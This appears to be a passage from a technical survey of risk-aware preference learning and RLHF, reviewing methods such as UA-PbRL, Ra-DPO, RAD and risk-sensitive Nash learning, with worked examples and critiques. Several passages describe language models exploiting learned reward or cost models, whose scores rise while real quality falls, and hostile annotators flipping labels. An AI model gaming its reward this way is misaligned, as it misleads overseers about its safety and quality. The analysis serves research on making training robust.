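In all nine tasks, UA-PbRL has a better worst-case return than every baseline in the paper, and in eight it spends the least time in risky conditions on average. Some of the leads are uncertain, since the standard deviation between runs is 59 points in the first maze and 55 in the third. On Swimmer, its caution leads to the lowest mean return of all seven methods. Both main components seem to matter. On Ant, the worst-case return falls from −2,215 to −2,577 when a uniform prior replaces the learned one, and to −2,635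 when the mean replaces CVaR.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models and asked GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of the original models on 280 test prompts. The models trained with UA-PbRL won 61.1% and 65.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 59.3% for standard training. A third method, which models hidden differences between annotators, won 60.7% and 62.9% of the time. With only 280 prompts, these results are too close to UA-PbRL's to show which method is better.

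These results do not isolate the effect of caution about the reward. In the mazes and on Ant and Swimmer, the risky region has few comparisons and is also physically noisy, during both data collection and testing, so a method that avoided only the noise would also look good. A cleaner test would include a noisy region with many comparisons and a region with little noise and few comparisons.

For the tasks with human labels, Xu and colleagues added random penalties, such as a 10% chance of losing 70 points when HalfCheetah runs too fast. But they took the labels from an existing collection for the original tasks, which have no such penalty, so the robot can't have learned from them that speed was dangerous. They attribute the success to fast running being rare in the data. The method therefore works here because the rare behaviour happened to be dangerous. The same caution would also count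 against an emergency stop in front of a pedestrian, because such stops are rare too.

### Caution offline, optimism online

Optimism made sense for the regret bounds because an online learner can find out that it was wrong. UA-PbRL gets no further feedback, so it has reason to be cautious. Suppose the robot can try the footpath once and learn from the operator's reaction whether the residents mind. If they don't, it gains 1 point over the street on each of the next 1,000 trips. If they do, it loses 9 points once. Without further feedback, a robot that chose the footpath would have the same 5% chance of being wrong, but it would then lose 9 points on every trip, or 9,000 in total.

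A learner that applied CVaR to its reward uncertainty online would refuse the footpath, so it would never receive the reaction and would keep refusing. If the footpath is in fact fine, its regret grows by at least 1 point every episode. But optimism is still the wrong rule online when one attempt could be ruinous. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road.

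In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) use one formula for both optimism and pessimism. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and add or subtract a multiple of the value that the best policy would have under that reward. Adding this term online favours rewards under which that value is high, so the learner tests them, while subtracting it offline favours rewards under which the value is low. They first centre all rewards on a fixed policy, because otherwise the arbitrary zero point of the reward would dominate the term. For linear rewards, they prove guarantees that match the usual rates for each setting, but for average reward rather than CVaR.

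*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar change of sign. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β) under a Bayesian average and μ − σ²/(2β) under an imagined adversary, where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

With such a penalty, a learner may need neither optimism nor pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that acting on the current estimate gives regret of order log K online and matches the earlier rates offline. The penalty prevents any optimal policy from making an action vastly more or less likely than the reference policy does, so the reference data cover the actions the learner might choose. This protection weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. If rewards differ by at most 1 and β = 0.1, an optimal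 policy can still make an action up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does.

### When all the judges make the same mistake

Caution about the reward helps when data are scarce, but it offers little protection against consistent errors. When the camera angle hides the lawn, 73% of judges prefer the lawn trip, so the fitted reward difference is 1, although the true difference is −2. With 10 answers, the standard error of the fitted difference is about 0.7 and its CVaR at 0.1 is about −0.25, so the robot stays on the street. With 1,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the CVaR rises to about 0.9, so the robot crosses the lawn. The robot switches to the lawn at around 16 answers.

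An adversary who consistently reverses the lawn labels has the same effect. Ni and Lai's confidence set stays wider because it allows for up to C false labels, whereas an ordinary posterior is computed as if every label were honest.

Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement has the same weakness. When the models give similar scores, σ² is close to zero, and the cautious formula subtracts almost nothing however wrong μ is. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles prevented none of the five ways it examined in which language models exploit a learned reward, because every reward model in the ensemble scored the exploiting outputs higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators eventually got worse at school mathematics problems while its reward kept rising.

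*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error is harmless if it raises the scores of all answers to a question equally, because it doesn't affect which answer wins. A shared error that depends on the answer survives averaging, and a learner can exploit it.

Tests with random noise can therefore make a method look more reliable than it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports almost no safety violations when Gaussian noise of 10% to 30% perturbs the annotations. The method discounts rewards on which annotators or models disagree. Independent noise causes such disagreement, but a blind spot that they share does not.

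Checking the uncertainty estimates against fresh labels doesn't help if the labels come from the same kind of judges. *RewardUQ* requires a reward model's confidence bounds to be well calibrated to the true preference probabilities. In the lawn example, the model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the lawn, and 73% of new judges using the same camera do, so the prediction looks well calibrated even if the camera misleads them.

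A designer can add the missing uncertainty by giving some prior probability to the explanation that the camera hides the damage. Lawn comparisons can't rule out that explanation, since both explanations predict 73%. If it has a probability of only 5% and implies a value of −2, the lawn's CVaR at 0.1 falls to about −0.5, and the robot stays on the street until someone inspects the grass.

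## Risk-aware preference training of language models

Developers of language models collect the same kind of data as the robot's designer, but far more of it. People read a prompt and two responses and say which they prefer. The response serves as the trajectory, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a token has only one possible result, so the transitions are known and deterministic. The randomness comes from the prompts that users send and from the model, which draws each token from a probability distribution.

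Training also starts from a working model. This reference model, π_ref, has usually learned from examples of good answers, and developers don't want to lose what it can do. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a Bradley-Terry reward r to the comparisons and then trains a policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

over prompts x and responses y. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

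Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the loss −log σ(u), where

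u = β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

DPO optimises average reward and treats every label as an honest Bradley-Terry answer. It is also exposed to the problem of the 50 collision labels that all favoured the street, where the fitted difference went to infinity. If a dataset has one comparison per prompt, every label is unanimous, and the model can always lower its loss by making the rejected response rarer. Only early stopping and the evidence from similar prompts hold a false label back. (R³M, the method that limits the influence of each label, also extends to DPO.)

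### Ra-DPO and the risk of drifting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a risk measure to DPO. They worry that a model which drifts far from its reference loses some of its reasoning ability, and that a penalty on average drift doesn't control this tightly enough. Their method, Ra-DPO, has three steps:

1. Assume that a response's reward is a sum of rewards for its tokens, and value a partial text with a nested risk measure such as nested CVaR.
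2. At every position, look for next-token probabilities that maximise the advantage of the chosen token, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The advantage is the value of the text with that token, minus a risk-adjusted value over the tokens that the reference model might have chosen.
3. Solve for the best policy, as in DPO, and insert it into the Bradley-Terry model.

The predicted probability that a judge prefers y_w is then σ(u − δ), with

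δ = β · D(y_l) − β · D(y_w), and D(y) = Σ_t Φ[log(π_ref(z)/π(z))].

Here z is a token that the reference model might sample at position t of the response, and Φ is the risk measure. If Φ is the mean, D is a sum of ordinary KL divergences and the method becomes TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO.

Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the trained model gives them 95% and 5%. The log ratios are −0.05 and 0.69. Their mean under the reference model is 0.02, so the change has little effect on TDPO, but the average over the worst tenth is 0.69.

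The model can lower the first version of the loss, −log σ(u − δ), by drifting less along rejected responses or by drifting more along preferred ones. The second version removes the incentive to drift more along preferred responses by treating D(y_w) as a constant during each update. It also multiplies the whole correction by an adjustable weight.

The CVaR formula in the appendix averages the largest log ratios, which belong to tokens that have become less likely. If training raises a harmful token's probability from 0.1% to 5%, its log ratio is strongly negative and is left out of the average. The other tokens lose about a twentieth of their probability, so the penalty is only 0.05. Ra-DPO therefore guards against forgetting far more than against new bad behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not be fully effective against toxic or harmful content.

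Their theorem and lemmas give the best policy in closed form and the preference probability above, but they don't bound the number of comparisons the method needs or the harm from false labels. The derivation also needs repairs. The basic recursion applies the risk measure to the value of the next text, which is certain once the model has chosen a token, so the measure has no effect. The proof of the main theorem instead applies the measure to the reference model's choice of token. The proof then moves a minus sign inside Φ, which works for CVaR only if Φ also switches from the lowest outcomes to the highest.

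Another lemma states that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if its average advantage is non-negative everywhere. The proof defines the new policy's value as its average return, so the lemma doesn't show that the tail of the new policy's returns is any better.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews. They also fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 labelled dialogues. They measured drift and reward accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model's implied reward ranks the preferred response higher. In most settings, models trained with Ra-DPO drifted less than those trained with TDPO and had similar or higher accuracy. In a test with three random seeds, the Ra-DPO models again drifted less, and their accuracy was comparable and steadier.

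Ra-DPO penalizes drift more heavily than TDPO at the same nominal weight, because the average over the worst tokens is never below the mean. One would therefore expect it to drift less. A fairer comparison would tune both methods to the same drift and then compare accuracy. Both measures are also averages, so they don't show whether the rare large deviations that motivated the method became rarer.

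On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of the time after a correction for length, against 52.2% to 53.0% for TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. Without the correction, all seven methods won between 51.1% and 53.5% of the time, with margins of nearly two points. The paper describes these as wins over a GPT-4 baseline, which is hard to believe for models this small. It also says the evaluation is based on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia assistant, and doesn't say clearly which model was the opponent and which was the judge.

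### Why a limit on average harm is not enough

Zhang and colleagues recommend modelling harm separately, as Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) does. Its annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness labels train a reward model, and the harm labels train a cost model that assigns higher costs to more harmful responses. The policy then maximises reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping its average cost below a limit.

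In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an average can hide rare, severe harm. The table compares a reference model with two hypothetical successors.

| Cost of responses | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Next 40% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Linear weighting | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
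| CVaR at 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 9 |

A and B have the same average cost, so any limit on average cost accepts both or rejects both, even though A's worst responses are much worse than the reference model's. First-order stochastic dominance distinguishes them. One cost distribution is stochastically smaller than another if it is no higher at any quantile or, equivalently, if it is no more likely to exceed any threshold. B's cost distribution is stochastically smaller than the reference model's, but A's is not, because a tenth of A's responses have a cost above 12 and none of the reference model's do.

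Dominance is a strong condition because it ensures that many risk measures do not get worse. For costs, the spectral risk measures introduced earlier take the form ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and the weights w average 1. The linear weighting in the table has w(q) = 2q. If the cost does not increase at any quantile, none of these weighted averages can increase.

### What RAD enforces

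RAD, the training method of Chittepu and colleagues, doesn't require dominance. It requires that the weighted improvement over the reference model,

G = ∫ w(q) · (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))⁺ dq,

reaches some target g. The plus sign means that G counts quantiles where the policy is better and ignores those where it is worse. With equal weights, G is 1.8 for model A and 1.4 for model B. A target of 1.5 would accept A, with its worse tail, and reject B, which dominates the reference.

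Putting the weight on the worst tenth corrects this case, since G becomes 0 for A and 1 for B. But the same trade-off can occur within the worst tenth. If half of it has a cost of 6 and the other half a cost of 20, G is 2 while CVaR rises from 10 to 13.

In the paper's main identity, the fall in the spectral measure equals G minus a reverse gap, which adds up the weighted quantiles where the policy is worse. Meeting the target therefore guarantees an improvement of g only if the reverse gap is zero. Chittepu and colleagues expect it to approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't ensure this. A designer could limit the spectral measure directly by requiring G minus the reverse gap to be at least g, or could require dominance, which means a reverse gap of zero at every quantile.

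To train with G, RAD turns it into an optimal-transport problem, the problem of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible:

1. Sample responses from the policy, score them with the cost model, and take evenly spaced quantiles of the scores. Do the same for the reference model.
2. Match the two sets of quantiles, where pairing a policy cost c with a reference cost c′ incurs a charge of (c′ − c)⁺. With equal weights, the cheapest matching has a total charge of exactly G.
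3. Make the result smooth by adding a small reward for spreading the matches out. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this version by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until they have the right sums.
4. Compute how much G would change if each quantile moved. Every response earns a bonus for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, in proportion to that quantile's effect on G.
5. Update the policy on reward plus bonus, and raise the multiplier on the bonus if G is still below the target.

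Two features of this procedure weaken its control over the tail of the cost distribution. Apart from the effect of smoothing, G doesn't respond to changes in a quantile that stays worse than the reference, so reducing the cost of model A's worst responses from 14 to 11 would not change G. The exact formula in step 4 also divides by the density of costs at each quantile, which is unknown, and the researchers omit this division. It would matter most in the tail, where densities are low. If costs followed a normal distribution, the update would underweight the 95th percentile by a factor of about four relative to the median.

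### RAD against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. They gave RAD and Safe RLHF the same reward and cost models and equivalent targets, and ran each variant with three random seeds. The last two columns of the table show results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful.

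| Model | Safe responses | Weighted cost reduction against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 8 ± 11 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, single quantile | 88% ± 10 | −3 ± 11 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, linear | 94% ± 3 | 0 ± 12 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | 9 ± 9 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
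| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | 22 ± 10 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | 28 ± 15 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 57 ± 10 | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The power, exponential and Wang variants all weight worse responses more heavily, but by different amounts. The cost reductions are in arbitrary units and use each variant's own weights, so only their signs and margins of error mean much.

As its objective suggests, the CVaR variant has a clearly lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but its average cost is somewhat higher and it is somewhat less helpful. The paper's claim that RAD models consistently give more safe responses doesn't hold for equal weights or a single quantile. The same cost model was used to train the policies and to judge whether their responses are safe, so a policy that exploits the model's errors would also score well.

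On HarmBench, which has an independent judge, the CVaR variant's 4-point lead is smaller than the variation between seeds. The power and exponential variants lead by 8 to 10 points, which is more convincing. Part of any difference may come from the optimiser, because RAD uses a simpler policy-gradient method than the Safe RLHF runs. Comparing RAD with equal weights to RAD with tail weights avoids this problem, and tail weights also do better in that comparison.

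RAD measures risk over prompts and responses together, so harm can increase for one kind of prompt if it falls for others. Pooling costs across prompts also creates a problem, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how harmful those responses are overall. Labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe would resolve this. The paper follows Safe RLHF's modelling procedure, but for the cost model it describes only Bradley-Terry training, which uses comparisons. It assumes that the harm labels are honest, and its proofs concern only the learned costs.

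### Risk in a game between models

Another line of work drops the Bradley-Terry reward, which assumes that preferences never form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the one whose answer is preferred wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing on its own.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) replaces the average win rate in this game with a risk measure. Suppose answer X beats each of the opponent's likely answers 60% of the time, while answer Y beats half of them 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. Both win 60% on average, but CVaR at 0.5 is 60% for X and 25% for Y. If the reference model assigns them equal probability and β = 0.1, X is about 33 times as likely as Y at equilibrium.

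The framework allows for risk over annotators or the opponent's answers, which changes the equilibrium, and over prompts or sampled responses, which changes how training proceeds but not the equilibrium. The main analysis covers risk over the opponent's answers.

This choice fits poorly with the harms that motivate the paper, such as chatbots that reinforce delusions. The policy's score still averages over its own answers, so a rare catastrophic answer counts only in proportion to its probability. A win rate also can't fall below zero, so an answer that everybody finds slightly worse and one that ruins somebody's life can both lose every comparison and get the same win rate of zero.

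Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model can still train against itself when the game includes a risk measure. In the original game, this works because the two players' win rates always add up to 1. Their CVaRs don't, but for any given answer, the two players' risk-adjusted scores differ only by a constant, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. The paper's printed definition of a risk measure needs a correction, since it also requires better outcomes to have lower values, and no measure can meet both requirements. The paper's examples avoid this conflict by using the lower tail.

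They also prove that training converges quickly to a unique equilibrium, provided β is large enough for the chosen risk measure, and that the error from a fixed dataset of n samples shrinks like 1/n. However, a bias remains when each update estimates the risk from a few samples. In the yard example, with ten trips at α = 0.1, the estimated CVaR is the worst return, which is 3 whenever no collision happens. The estimate averages about −1, although the true value is −2, and averaging more batches of ten doesn't reduce this bias. A second process that tracks the bias during training can remove most of it. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies had better safety win rates, including on held-out kinds of harm, with no significant loss in preference win rate.

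### Neglected annotators and hostile ones

Horwitz and colleagues assume access to the true preference probabilities, so their results cover disagreement between people but not corrupted labels. The two problems need opposite treatment. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a careful answer to a reckless one nine times out of ten, and a hostile 10% always choose the reckless one. The careful answer wins 81% of comparisons. Under CVaR at 0.1 over annotators, however, the reckless answer scores 10% and the careful answer scores 0, because the hostile group makes up the careful answer's worst tenth.

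The objective has worked as designed, since it can't distinguish saboteurs from a minority with a real grievance. The trimming method for fixed datasets has the reverse problem, as it would discard both groups. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF and DPO assume a single preference model although users differ, so it isn't clear that they satisfy users even on average. To protect minorities, a developer therefore needs evidence beyond the labels about who the annotators are.

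Related methods each address one part of the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, address corrupted labels together with overoptimization and verbosity, but tail risk is not among the problems named in the title. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address errors in the learned reward. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, consider risk across several objectives, so that a high score for style can't make up for a safety failure. *DARC* reranks candidate responses without changing the model, and limits how much disagreement about a response is allowed.

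### Which assumptions of the regret theorems fail

| Method | Risk over | Labels | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO | The reference model's next tokens | Honest, Bradley-Terry | Form of the best policy and of the preference probability |
| RAD | Costs across prompts and responses | Honest, Bradley-Terry | Link between quantile gaps and spectral measures |
| Horwitz and colleagues | The opponent's answers | Honest, any preference model | Unique equilibrium, convergence, sample error |
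| Ni and Lai | Returns of whole trips | Up to C flipped | Regret bound |

One assumption in Ni and Lai is easier to meet with language models. Because the result of adding a token is certain, the term for learning the transitions disappears, at least for single responses without outside tools. The other assumptions still cause problems.

Their learner compares every trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory. If we treated a prompt's arrival as the first random step of an episode, judges would have to compare, for example, medical advice with a fixed answer to an unrelated prompt. Existing datasets contain only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and using a separate reference response for each prompt would not determine CVaR across prompts.

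The theorem also assumes a reward that is linear in known features. A neural reward model comes close if developers freeze the network and fit only its last layer, but that layer may have 2,000 inputs. With d = 2,000, κ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the leading term (d/κ)·√(K/α) falls below K only after a billion comparisons, even ignoring constants. The learner also cannot plan exactly, because it would have to search all policies and all plausible rewards together, with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. Real training instead adjusts the policy by gradient steps, which are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

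For a model that learns from a fixed dataset, as in DPO, the relevant results are those that allow for a corrupted share of the data, not regret bounds. These results concern average reward. The KL penalty also changes the objective, so a policy that is optimal with the penalty can have a worse CVaR than one that is optimal without it.

Even if all this could be fixed, the flip budget would be small. In a run of 170,000 comparisons, the size of the Anthropic collection, the corruption term in Ni and Lai's bound equals the ordinary term at about √(αK) = 130 flips for α = 0.1, or fewer than one label in a thousand. If 5% of the labels were wrong in ways the link function doesn't predict, there would be 8,500 flips.
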